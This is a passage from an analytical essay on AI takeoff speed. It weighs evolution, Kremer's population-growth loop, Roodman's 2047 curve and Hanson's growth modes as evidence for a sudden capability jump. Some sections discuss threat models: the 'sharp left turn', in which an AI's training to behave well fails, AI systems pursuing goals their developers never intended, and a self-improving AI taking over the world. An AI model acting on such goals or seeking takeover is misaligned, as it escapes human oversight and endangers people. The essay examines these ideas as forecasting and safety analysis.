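Developers want useful systems from the start. If the ability to learn about any subject makes a system more useful, they will try to build it in early, even if the system becomes slower or more expensive. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. He observes that features of a technology often change abruptly when nobody is trying to improve them, and thinks human intelligence was one of those features.

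He adds that a single leap is limited evidence that intelligence tends to jump. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a shift in selection would have produced the human leap by itself, whether or not intelligence has a general tendency to jump. The leap then had at least a 25% chance of happening without such a tendency, so observing it can multiply the odds in favour of the tendency by at most four. Someone who started at 50% should end up no higher than 80%. The 25% is only an example, but the more plausible Christiano's explanation is, the less we can learn from the leap.

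### Why don't chimpanzees have more culture?

According to Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo named the argument. He examined it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), where he divided it into two questions. He gave a 50% probability that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% probability that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, though he found both questions hard to define.

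Chimpanzees have good social skills and general abilities such as memory, but they lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. Throat shape can't fully explain the lack of language, because parrots can form words and have no language either. Ngo considered three reasons why other species might lack these cultural skills and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

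| Why other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful to animals whose other abilities are below the human level | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly even if developers always aim for it |
| Selection does not favour it directly in such animals | 45% | Christiano's explanation is right |
| It is too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% | An important skill could appear quickly once others are in place |

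The first explanation fits research by Lewis and Laland on how accurately skills pass from one individual to another. Raising the success rate of each copy from 90% to 95% doubles the average length of a chain of copies. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable to a species that already copied fairly well, but do almost nothing for one that copied badly.

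The second explanation depends on how culture benefits individuals. The first animal able to speak would have had nobody to talk to. Even if others could understand, speakers might lie, and listeners might take useful information and give nothing back. Yet animals have evolved other kinds of helpful behaviour despite such problems, often by helping relatives first. Ngo found it hard to see why chimpanzees would help one another in some ways but never develop simple culture if culture was even more useful. He still gave this explanation the highest probability, because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees with useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

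In the comments on his post, he suggested a similar thought experiment in which people breed, in each generation, the monkeys that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, the monkeys' descendants should develop one much more smoothly than humans did. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking their progress would be about as abrupt as ours. Nobody can run this experiment, and what we know about chimpanzee culture doesn't show which view is right.

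### Could developers overlook something too?

Like natural selection, which may have missed a simple change for millions of years, AI researchers might miss one for long enough to cause a jump when they find it. Ngo's example is neural networks, the systems of simple connected units on which modern AI is based. Many researchers dismissed them after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen an animal learn from culture would have predicted how much culture could help chimpanzees.

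The growth of computing power could make such oversights matter more. An idea that only replaces some computing power matters less as computers get cheaper. But an idea for using more computing power has a larger effect the later someone discovers it. Ngo thought AI research might have moved from the first kind of idea to the second.

He also questioned whether developers really select for usefulness. A training algorithm produces most of a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its score on some task, and the developers may not understand why the result works. They may also be unable to specify the ability they want, so they train the system on something easier to measure and hope that wider skills follow. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text. An important skill that arises as a side effect can appear suddenly, as culture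 may have done in humans.

One commenter replied that this confuses how effective a selection process is with what it selects for. He imagined a physics student who studies some abstract algebra to understand relativity and, thanks to years of physics, learns it much faster than a beginner would. The student's knowledge of algebra would jump suddenly, while their knowledge of physics would grow steadily. It would be odd to blame the jump on a mistake in how the student learned, because the student wasn't trying to learn algebra before then. Similarly, natural selection was favouring reproduction, not culture. If people judge AI systems by their usefulness, he would expect usefulness to rise smoothly, even if people were as bad at searching for designs as natural selection is.

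I think this reply is right about companies but less clearly right about training. Companies compare systems by how useful they are, so they would probably notice an early, weak version of a valuable skill. But a training algorithm responds only to its own score. Christiano accepts that skills can jump within a run, but doubts that they jump across the whole field, where many teams are trying many things. Having many teams offers less protection if only a few companies can afford the largest runs, because a jump in one of those runs may then be a jump for the field.

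People can also make up for what an AI system lacks. A wild animal has to do everything it needs to survive, while a system that does only half of a job well can still be valuable if a person does the rest. Ngo mentions this as a reason for AI's economic value to grow fairly smoothly even when its abilities don't.

Another commenter combined Ngo's two probabilities. If the questions are independent, the chance that both answers are yes is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, which seems to leave an 85% chance that Christiano's argument fails. But Ngo had become only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff, and explained that such a narrow analysis leaves out most of the relevant considerations. Other readers disagreed about which side a yes to the first question would support. If simple changes would have given chimpanzees culture, then natural selection failed to produce them, as Christiano argues,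 but small changes to a mind can also have enormous effects.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

Yudkowsky relies on that second reading in a written exchange with Christiano about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argues that chimpanzees achieve so little because their intelligence isn't general. Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks like making handaxes and outwitting other people, yet much the same brains later coped with the physics, chemistry and metallurgy of a nuclear power plant. Natural selection could not have prepared any animal for each of these subjects separately.

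Evolution adds genes gradually, and not many of them separate us from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a chimpanzee-like mind can open up many fields at once. He thinks Christiano can't dismiss this by pointing out that evolution was selecting for something else, because a small change could have that effect anyway. In Yudkowsky's view, Christiano starts by assuming that progress is smooth and then looks for reasons to set aside the main exception.

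He concedes that generality might develop along a different curve when developers aim for it directly. He also thinks training algorithms can already pick up huge numbers of shallow patterns from data, which made the AI of 2021 broader in some ways than an animal at a similar stage. He finds it plausible that the first fully general AI will be weaker than a human. But developers could then give it a hundred times as much computing power, and he sees no reason why that should take long enough for the economy to adjust.

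Yudkowsky argues that a small difference in technology can make a large difference in impact. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech," he says, but nowhere near 10% of our impact on the world. He also can't think of a company before Amazon that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10% as much as Amazon. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to earlier AI technology but broke the existing trend in playing strength.

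The comparison with chimpanzees is less striking when early humans are included. *Homo sapiens* 100,000 years ago had brains much like ours but far less than 10% of our present impact, so most of today's gap between humans and chimpanzees opened after our brains had changed, as knowledge built up.

He answers a further claim by Christiano with the arithmetic of nuclear reactions. Christiano thinks that before AI is great at improving itself, it will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replies that the mediocre stage might come only a month or even an hour earlier, because a slight change in the multiplication factor k has huge effects. A gain of 1 adds up to these totals as it leads to further gains:

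| Rounds of improvement | Total gain with k = 0.999 | Total gain with k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million |

The two cases end up very far apart, but only after thousands of rounds. The whole table covers less than three hours if each round takes a second, and 192 years if each takes a week. A threshold in k therefore produces a sudden change only if the rounds are short or k keeps rising well above 1. The evolution of humans from apes can't show whether either will be true of AI.

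### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope was responding to a more specific prediction, which Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares called the "sharp left turn". In 2022 Soares made a claim about speed, predicting that some team's AI would begin to apply its abilities so widely that it mastered fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. It might need no specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolving for rocket engineering. He also made a claim about the AI's goals, expecting the training that had made it behave well to fail at the same time.

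Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) starts from the fact that nearly everything an animal's brain learns during its life disappears when it dies, and only a slight change in the mix of genes carries over to the next generation. But people also pass on part of what they learn. Because brains learn so much faster than genes change, even a small part makes an enormous difference.

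He estimates how much with deliberately cautious figures. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

If only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns becomes a permanent part of culture, that still amounts to about 126,000 updates. Genetic evolution makes one update per generation, so culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast.

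The estimate treats one update in a brain as equal in value to one genetic update across a whole species. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better, but no one has measured the value of either kind. The share of learning that gets passed on is also unknown. Even if it were only one ten-millionth, culture would still be about 126 times as fast as genes, so his conclusion that culture is much faster doesn't depend on the exact share.

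The estimate can't explain the long gap between the first modern-sized brains and the first farms. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn, so our ancestors didn't go from losing everything to keeping a useful share in a single step. Something else must have determined when knowledge started to build up quickly, perhaps how accurately people copied each other, how many people there were, or how useful their existing knowledge was. Pope may have the right mechanism, but the record suggests its effect was less abrupt than he implies.

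### Does AI training waste as much?

Training would resemble evolution if developers created millions of small models, let each one learn a great deal, then deleted them all and kept only a slight adjustment to the design. Pope points out that this would be a terrible use of computing power. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one large model and experiment relatively little with designs. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and Pope doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final training run.

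Developers usually train a new model from scratch, which wastes the work that went into older ones. But even perfect reuse would be a modest gain, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only 11% as much as the newest, since 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on comes to 1/9. If each uses three times as much, they used 50%. Either gain would be far smaller than the factor of a billion that Pope sees between brain learning and evolution.

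He thinks a fast takeoff could still happen in two ways. AI systems could take over more and more of AI research, or they could seek out new data that teach them useful skills, such as by running rapid biology experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap because neither would suddenly release so much unused learning.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that these two routes closely resemble human culture. He compares AI systems that improve AI training to people working out how to teach others, and systems that gather data for their successors to parents preparing lessons for their children. He also asks why the hidden reserve has to be a billionfold. He thinks progress might become orders of magnitude faster anyway if many copies of a system could do human-level research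 at computer speed. This is a good reason to expect acceleration, but it rests on facts about software, not on human evolution.

### Can a leap we understand still be evidence?

Pope claims that once we know why humans leapt ahead, and know that the cause is absent from AI, we can learn nothing more from evolution about how fast AI will improve. He gives the analogy of a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers don't use landmines, so they needn't worry that their cars will explode for the same reason.

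Mowshowitz answers that if such a company had built the world's best-selling cars, that would be well worth knowing. He then asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed through millions of years of slow, steady progress. We would surely then consider a sudden leap in AI less likely than we do now, so the leap that humans did make must raise our estimate.

Pope's position is the extreme case of Christiano's calculation. If Pope's mechanism made the human leap almost certain, the leap was equally likely whether or not intelligence has a general tendency to jump, so it is no evidence for such a tendency. But if we are only 50% confident in his explanation, the leap can double the odds that the tendency exists, which could raise someone's estimate from 50% to 67%. A plausible explanation therefore makes the human case weak evidence, as Pope says, but Mowshowitz is right that we shouldn't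 ignore it unless we are sure of the explanation.

### Judging ideas as well as passing them on

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that Pope mostly explains how people share ideas, while scientific progress also requires them to produce ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those.

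Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. They can tell when an idea makes sense, and this judgement improves with practice. AI systems can improve in a similar way where something external checks their work. The rules of chess determined who had won each game played by AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, and software can check formal proofs. No software can similarly check how well a business is run or most scientific work.

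Byrnes replaces evolution with a story about a designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago, leaves them alone and comes back today. Their brains have hardly changed, but they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Ev is like the programmers of a future AI, and everything people have done since she left is like what the AI might learn by itself. Byrnes doesn't think this was a one-time gain, and he expects Ev to be even more surprised if she returns in another 100,000 years. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) concludes from the story that the main risk is a learning process left to run without close supervision, whether or not it has anything like generations.

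Ev's story is a better comparison than evolution, but she would have found little change for most of the 100,000 years. Byrnes himself expects the transition to AI that learns without limit to be more gradual than a single training run, and suggests it might take a couple of years.

### What current systems keep

In January 2025, Byrnes thought that no publicly available model combined all three parts of this process to any significant degree. A model could correct a mistake while solving a problem, but the correction lasted only for that conversation unless developers used it in later training. Scientists who notice a mistake can drop the false belief permanently, and later textbooks can leave it out.

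Pope's argument has a gap. Although little learning is lost between training runs, a great deal can be lost when people use the finished model. It may solve the same difficult problem for thousands of users, starting from nothing each time.

Assistants and coding agents now commonly save notes that they can read in later sessions. These notes are a simple form of accumulated knowledge, but the model's parameters usually stay the same, so the notes help only as far as the model can find and apply them. If a model in use processed ten times as much text as it did in training, and could turn all of it into lasting skill, it would have about ten times as much experience to draw on. That might cause a noticeable jump in ability, but the increase in experience would be far smaller than a factor of a billion.

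Some readers of Pope's essay thought the comparison with evolution fit newer "reasoning" models better, because these models write out a long chain of thought before answering. One asked whether training on such chains recreates the conditions of evolution, with a long run of fast thinking inside a slow process that only scores the result. Another replied that developers can train a model on its reasoning as well as its final answer. The model also begins each new chain with everything it learned in training, whereas a newborn animal has to start learning again.

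Byrnes notes that these models do better on new problems in science and mathematics after practising on problems with known answers. He had also heard that their poetry did not improve, or even got slightly worse, which would fit his view that judgement is the harder part to automate.

AI systems that do research avoid much of the loss because the company keeps their code and experimental results after the session ends and can use them to build the next model. Current systems therefore support Pope's claim that AI has no untapped reserve as large as the one humans had, but not the stronger claim that AI already keeps everything it learns.

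### The comparison in a popular book

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the comparison to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use evolution mainly to warn about AI systems' goals. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but people invented contraception, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to end up pursuing goals their developers never intended. They also see the difference between humans and chimpanzees as a sign that ability can rise steeply beyond some threshold.

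The philosopher William MacAskill answered that developers have much more control over training than natural selection had over us. He and another reviewer, Clara Collier of *Asterisk* magazine, also thought the book relied on a sudden leap in AI ability without properly arguing for it. The contraception example can't show that such a leap would happen, because a system could acquire the wrong goals slowly or quickly.

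The table separates the points that matter for the speed of AI progress from those that don't.

| Point of comparison | Human evolution | AI development | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selection favours | Having more descendants | Usefulness, though training often rewards a rough substitute | A jump |
| Effects of small changes in design | Possibly very large, since humans and chimpanzees are so similar | Sometimes large, as with AlphaGo | A jump |
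| Learning lost between generations | Nearly all of it until culture preserved some | Little in training, more when people use the model | A jump |
| Help with weaknesses | An animal mostly has to manage by itself | People can do what the system can't | A jump, by making one less likely |
| Computing power | Brain size tripled over millions of years | Each leading model uses several times as much as the last | A jump, if researchers find an important idea late |
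| Judging ideas and building on them | People can do this in any field | Systems do it best where something can check the answer | Acceleration, and a jump if the ability arrives suddenly |
| Redesigning the learner | People have not redesigned their brains | AI systems can help to design their successors | Acceleration |
| Keeping to the original goal | People use contraception | Systems may pursue goals that nobody intended | Neither |

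## Has technology accelerated, and what made it do so?

Technological history is easier to measure than the evolution of the brain, because researchers have tried to estimate past population and output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts world output at $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BC and $73.6 trillion in 2019, a 46,000-fold increase. He assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC, which implies a population of four million. By 2019 there were 7.7 billion people, producing about $9,600 each. Output therefore doubled about 15.5 times. Population growth accounts for 11 of those doublings and income growth for the rest.

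Output has also taken less and less time to double. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years. Hardly anyone disputes that growth is much faster now than before farming, but there is disagreement about whether it sped up smoothly or in a few steps, and why.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998) describes two million years of economic output with three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. In each mode, output grew by a factor of a few hundred, about a hundred times as fast as in the mode before. If an industrial economy doubles every 10 to 20 years, this pattern implies that a farming economy doubled every 1,000 to 2,000 years and a hunting economy every 100,000 to 200,000.

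In the simplest version of the model, total output is the sum of several exponentially growing parts, all present from the start. A fast-growing part is too small to notice at first, then takes over. Suppose farming produces 1,000 units and doubles every 1,000 years, while industry produces 1 unit and doubles every 10 years. Industry makes up only 3% of the total after 50 years, about half after 100 years, and 97% after 150 years. Hanson also tried a version in which one growth mode can depend on another. Its results suggest that farming replaced hunting, whereas industry and farming complemented each other, which made the Industrial Revolution a smoother transition.

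If the next mode is again a hundred times as fast, the economy will double every five to ten weeks. Hanson describes a doubling time "measured in days, not years" in his abstract, while Yudkowsky reports Hanson's forecast as between a month and a year. Yudkowsky's range would be a speedup of 20 to 240 times over a doubling time of 20 years. Hanson thought the new mode might appear within a century, because growing a few hundredfold takes only about eight doublings. He called the evidence weak, and three modes provide only two jumps to extrapolate from.

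Growth is exponential within each mode but faster than exponential across the sequence of modes. Roodman notes that growth would become infinite if new modes kept arriving on this pattern. If the next mode doubled every 73 days and lasted for eight doublings, or 584 days, the mode after it would last less than six days, and all the modes after that would together last less than two hours.

### More people, more ideas

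Hanson's modes describe the speed-ups but don't explain them. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation that doesn't need separate modes: more people produce more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people.

A simple version of his model takes only a few lines. Let P be the number of people and A the level of technology, and suppose that the amount of land is fixed. Extra workers on the same land add less and less, so let output be

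A × P^(2/3)

The first assumption, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that when output per person rises above subsistence, more children survive and the population grows until output per person falls back to subsistence. Output per person is A/P^(1/3), so if it always returns to the same level, P must rise in proportion to the cube of A. Doubling technology therefore supports eight times as many people.

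The second assumption is that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone else can then use it. Technology then grows by a percentage that is proportional to the number of people:

(dA/dt)/A = gP

Since P rises with the cube of A, its percentage growth is three times as fast:

dP/dt = 3gP²

This is the same as the folded equation dy/dt = y^a with a = 2, apart from a constant. The growth rate, 3gP, is proportional to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and P reaches infinity in a finite time.

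The result doesn't require ideas to stay equally easy to find. Each doubling of technology puts eight times as many people to work on the next one, so the loop keeps accelerating unless each person's contribution to the growth rate falls to an eighth or less. The general form is

dP/dt = sP^(1+B)

where B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and superexponential if B is above 0, and each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before.

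Kremer tested his model on population estimates going back a million years, and his results for B included 1.03 and 1.22. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds a similar pattern in the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of output, where growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy.

Such equations give absurd forecasts if taken literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population figures and concluded that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year.

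### A curve that ends in 2047

Roodman's version of the equation adds random shocks to the economy at every moment. An epidemic, for example, might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. This let him calculate a range of possible histories and see where the real one fell. His model fits closely, with most of the real figures since 10,000 BC lying between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions.

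His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Starting from output in 2019, the model gives an even chance that output becomes infinite by 2047. The date depends only moderately on which data he uses.

| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC (preferred version) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with the earliest figures cut by 63% and later ones by less | 0.49 | 2050 |
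| The same, with the earliest figures multiplied by 2.7 and later ones by less | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BC, with one figure per decade since 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BC, with yearly figures since 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Infinite output would break the laws of physics, so Roodman takes the infinities in his model as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could grow enormously or collapse. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output soared and then fell to zero.

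The model also fits recent decades badly. If we ignore the random shocks, a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 has a growth rate of 1/(0.55 × years remaining), or about 6.5% for 2019 and 8.7% for 2026. The world economy grows by only about 3% a year. Roodman finds that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was high compared with his model's predictions, and that growth since 1960 has fallen increasingly short of them.

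*1960*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes this break as the end of a nearly perfect trend. It claims that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite growth around the early 21st century. Roodman's results suggest otherwise, because when he used only the data before each date, he often could not get a stable estimate for the earliest dates, and the estimates stabilized only around 1500.

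When the record starts in 1 million BC, the version of the model with yearly recent figures gives a 98% chance that growth never takes off. Output died away in 98 of 99 simulated histories. Either our ancestors were very lucky, or the same equation can't describe people before and after they had language. Roodman accepts that his model leaves out a great deal, and prefers to start in 10,000 BC partly for this reason.

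### Why did the loop break?

Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to a larger population. That stopped when richer families began to have fewer children instead of more. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

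If the population stays fixed, technology still grows under the second equation, but the growth rate gP no longer rises. Growth is exponential if ideas stay equally easy to find, and slower than exponential if they get harder to find. In the second case, growth can stay steady only if the number of people looking for ideas keeps rising for some other reason.

The American record doesn't neatly fit the economist Charles Jones's proposal that population growth is the most plausible source of steady economic growth. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. Roodman points out that standard economic models produce steady growth only when economists build it into the assumptions. We therefore understand the acceleration better than the steady growth that followed it.

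It is also unclear whether smaller families had to break the loop. In an illustrative model of Roodman's, technology lowers the number of children but raises education enough to offset the loss, and the economy still explodes. More education can in principle make up for fewer people, so smaller families explain the break only if education did not rise enough.

AI could restore the feedback loop. Economic models that produce steady growth today typically predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers very effectively, according to a report for Open Philanthropy. More output would buy more machines, which would produce more output, without the wait for new workers to grow up. In another post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman writes that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but that we can't be sure whether the current one will.

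### How many minds were searching?

Yudkowsky assumes that the human brain's optimisation power stayed constant while its products improved ever faster. But if the number of brains rose 1,900-fold after 10,000 BC, total human optimisation power was far from constant.

Years of human life give a rough idea of the difference. Kremer and Roodman use population estimates of one million in 300,000 BC and 3.3 million in 25,000 BC. On those figures, foragers lived a total of nearly 600 billion years between 300,000 and 10,000 BC. People lived about half as many, 300 billion, between 1960 and 2019. Calendar time is therefore a poor measure of effort here, as it was in Kurzweil's graph, and a graph of inventions against years of human life would show much less acceleration.

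Yudkowsky doubts that population size matters this much. In his 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he calls it unlikely that a hundred times as many people led to a hundred times as much useful thought accumulating each year, especially before writing and telephones. Many people must have had the same idea, and many good ideas must have been lost when the people who had them died.

This is a fair criticism of Kremer's second assumption, but it only weakens the feedback loop. If a hundred times as many people produce only ten times as much progress, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of the population, which makes B equal to 0.5. Each doubling still takes about 30% less time than the last. Roodman's estimate of B is close to 0.5.

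People also became better connected, which should have increased the effect of larger populations on technological progress. The historian Ian Morris, in an interview about *whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, describes a shift from tens of thousands of local experiments towards a single global one. Around 32,000 BC, hunter-gatherers at Sungir, northeast of Moscow, buried their dead in clothes covered with thousands of hand-drilled beads, but such elaborate burials soon stopped there, as they did in other places where they appeared. Later collapses were larger, but recoveries were faster, which Morris attributes to some regions always escaping collapse.

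Population growth weakens Yudkowsky's claim that a constant optimiser produced accelerating results, since some of the acceleration came from having more optimisers. But if Kremer is right, it also supports Yudkowsky's case by providing a historical example of folding in, because technology increased the number of minds improving technology. Yudkowsky observes that people never used the gains from farming, science or computers to make their brains larger or faster, but for thousands of years they did use them to support more people, which may have shortened doubling times.

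### How much of the record is guesswork?

All these fits depend on estimates for periods in which nobody counted people or measured output. Ben Garfinkel argues that the estimates can't support these fits. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he tested the claim that growth tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century, and found very little evidence for it.

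As far as he can tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best-founded datasets he looked at, some of them archaeological, fit the claim slightly worse than they fit its rivals. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition explains this at least as well as a long accelerating trend does. He also thinks Kremer probably overstates how much innovation contributed to earlier growth.

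Roodman's notes on his sources give more reasons for doubt. Estimates of past populations rarely differ by more than 30%, but that is partly because authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC that seems to contain an arithmetical error, since the area and population density behind it imply 9.65 million. For many dates before 1500, Roodman had no income figures and assumed that income rose and fell with population. In his series, average income therefore falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe.

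A modest error in one early population estimate can reverse the apparent trend. If there were roughly 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 200 million in AD 1 and 450 million in 1500, the population doubled about every 1,770 years in the first period and every 1,280 in the second, so growth sped up. If there were instead 300 million people in AD 1, the doubling times were about 1,610 and 2,560 years, so growth slowed down. Roodman's checks with higher and lower early figures don't rule out this kind of error, because they move all the early figures in the same direction.

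In his reply, Christiano accepted much of this, including that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to show whether growth was speeding up. But he pointed out that removing them also removes some of the main evidence against smooth acceleration, since growth in that period was slower than a smooth curve predicts. He thinks three separate exponentials fit the more reliable data since 1500 very badly, even though they have more adjustable numbers than a single curve and so ought to fit better. In his view, people take separate revolutions seriously mainly because of a traditional story about history, which is no more reliable than the population figures.

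Another commenter found separate steps more believable because he could name specific causes for them. Christiano answered that too many causes would make the change look gradual again, unless something made them all happen at once. He thought the change from foraging to farming was the best candidate for a real step. If total food is what people find plus what they grow, the growth rate can change quickly once farming provides more food than foraging.

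The disagreement is partly about how strong a claim to test. In Kremer's stronger version, the growth rate rises in direct proportion to size, which corresponds to B = 1. But doubling times shrink whenever B is above 0, and Roodman's estimate is only 0.55. Evidence against Kremer's version may therefore not rule out the weaker claim that B is above 0. Garfinkel expected a more rigorous study of the archaeological data by Alex Lintz to supersede much of his own analysis.

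The weaker conclusion, that growth was slow for a very long time and is now much faster, still holds. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, describes it as undisputed that the period since the Industrial Revolution is much shorter than earlier periods and has had far faster growth. If a new growth mode caused that, the post notes, we can still ask whether another will follow. Without the smooth curve, we lose the date of 2047, but growth could still accelerate again.

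### Did changes to the optimiser matter most?

Yudkowsky thinks that changes to the optimiser itself mark the great turning points of history. In his 2008 reply, *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson turned this view into a ranking to compare with the historical record.

| Kind of change | Examples | Expected effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| A new main optimiser | Natural selection, brains with culture, AI that can redesign itself | Largest |
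| An improvement to the existing optimiser | Cells, sex, writing, science | Much smaller |
| An invention that makes other inventions possible | Farming would belong here | Smaller still |

The fossil record doesn't clearly support the ranking. Hanson lists five dramatic events between 3.8 billion and 600 million years ago, from the first cells to the first multicellular animals. At most two of them, cells and sex, are improvements to the optimiser, and none is a new main optimiser. He also thinks the beginning of human culture is barely noticeable in fossils. One commenter disagreed, because large North American animals disappeared around when people arrived. Hanson admits that fossils are a poor guide to which innovations mattered most.

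The economic record provides a better test. Humans, farming and industry each changed the growth rate by a similar factor, whereas the ranking implies that the arrival of humans should stand out. Hanson also doubts that writing caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers. He thinks it more likely that people gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. The dates make his case stronger than he claims, since farming began more than 5,000 years before writing.

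He makes a similar argument about industry. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places with little effect. He guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. He concludes that an AI able to rewrite itself would not necessarily know which changes would help, so gaining that ability might not be very dramatic.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky concedes that farming was a watershed but argues that it sped up history mainly by leading to better ways of thinking. In his account, settled farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts and then to writing. Farming also produced the surpluses and cities that supported specialists. He suspects that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject achieves more than a hundred farmers who think about it occasionally.

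He calls such a chain a cascade and thinks something similar happened in human evolution. Better understanding of other individuals may have led to better self-understanding, then language, politics and stronger selection for wit. A steady search can suddenly produce a great deal if it finds one improvement that leads to many others.

Kokotajlo found that output doubled rapidly between 4000 and 3000 BC, when cities and writing appeared, which fits this account fairly well. But much of that millennium had passed before writing began, and Garfinkel's doubts are especially serious for figures from this period.

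Cascades also make the ranking harder to test. If we credit farming with the writing it led to thousands of years later, we can count almost any important invention as a change to how people think. Yudkowsky admits that it is very difficult to predict what will start a cascade, so the explanation, though plausible, is easier to fit to past events than to use for forecasting.

### Which past events count?

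This dispute stems from a disagreement about what AI most resembles. Yudkowsky objects that every forecaster picks a different class of past events and gets a different answer. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints an exchange in which he calls a list of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry "the wrong list," because farming sets too low a standard.

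Hanson uses a different comparison, the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, to assess the idea that a small team or a single AI could improve itself until it took over the world. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team developed networked computers and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it first showed the public a computer mouse. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without ever pulling far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thinks most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, not just a few important ones.

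| Past events | What they suggest |
|---|---|
| Hunting, farming and industry as growth modes | An economy that doubles in between a month and a year |
| All output since 10,000 BC as one process | Runaway growth around 2047 |
| Growth in rich countries since 1820 | World growth of 2.5% a year or less by 2100 |
| Teams that improved their own tools | No small team pulls far ahead |
| Changes in the main optimiser | A bigger change than farming or industry |

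These classes contain very few events, so the conclusion depends mostly on which class is chosen. Hanson defends his by saying that it rests on well-tested ideas from social science and that Yudkowsky's rests on a new, untested theory. Yudkowsky replies that we should look for the mechanisms that produce growth instead of arguing about which events are similar.

Kremer's loop, one such mechanism, explains why growth could accelerate for thousands of years without changes in the brain, and why growth could stop accelerating while technology was still improving. If this explanation is right, AI will make growth accelerate again only if people can turn extra output into enough extra research, by machines or by people, to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

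## Why has progress stayed steady while research effort multiplied?

Computer chips are the strongest historical evidence that progress doesn't accelerate automatically. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. Chip designers had far better tools by 2014, yet they needed many more people to keep up the same pace.

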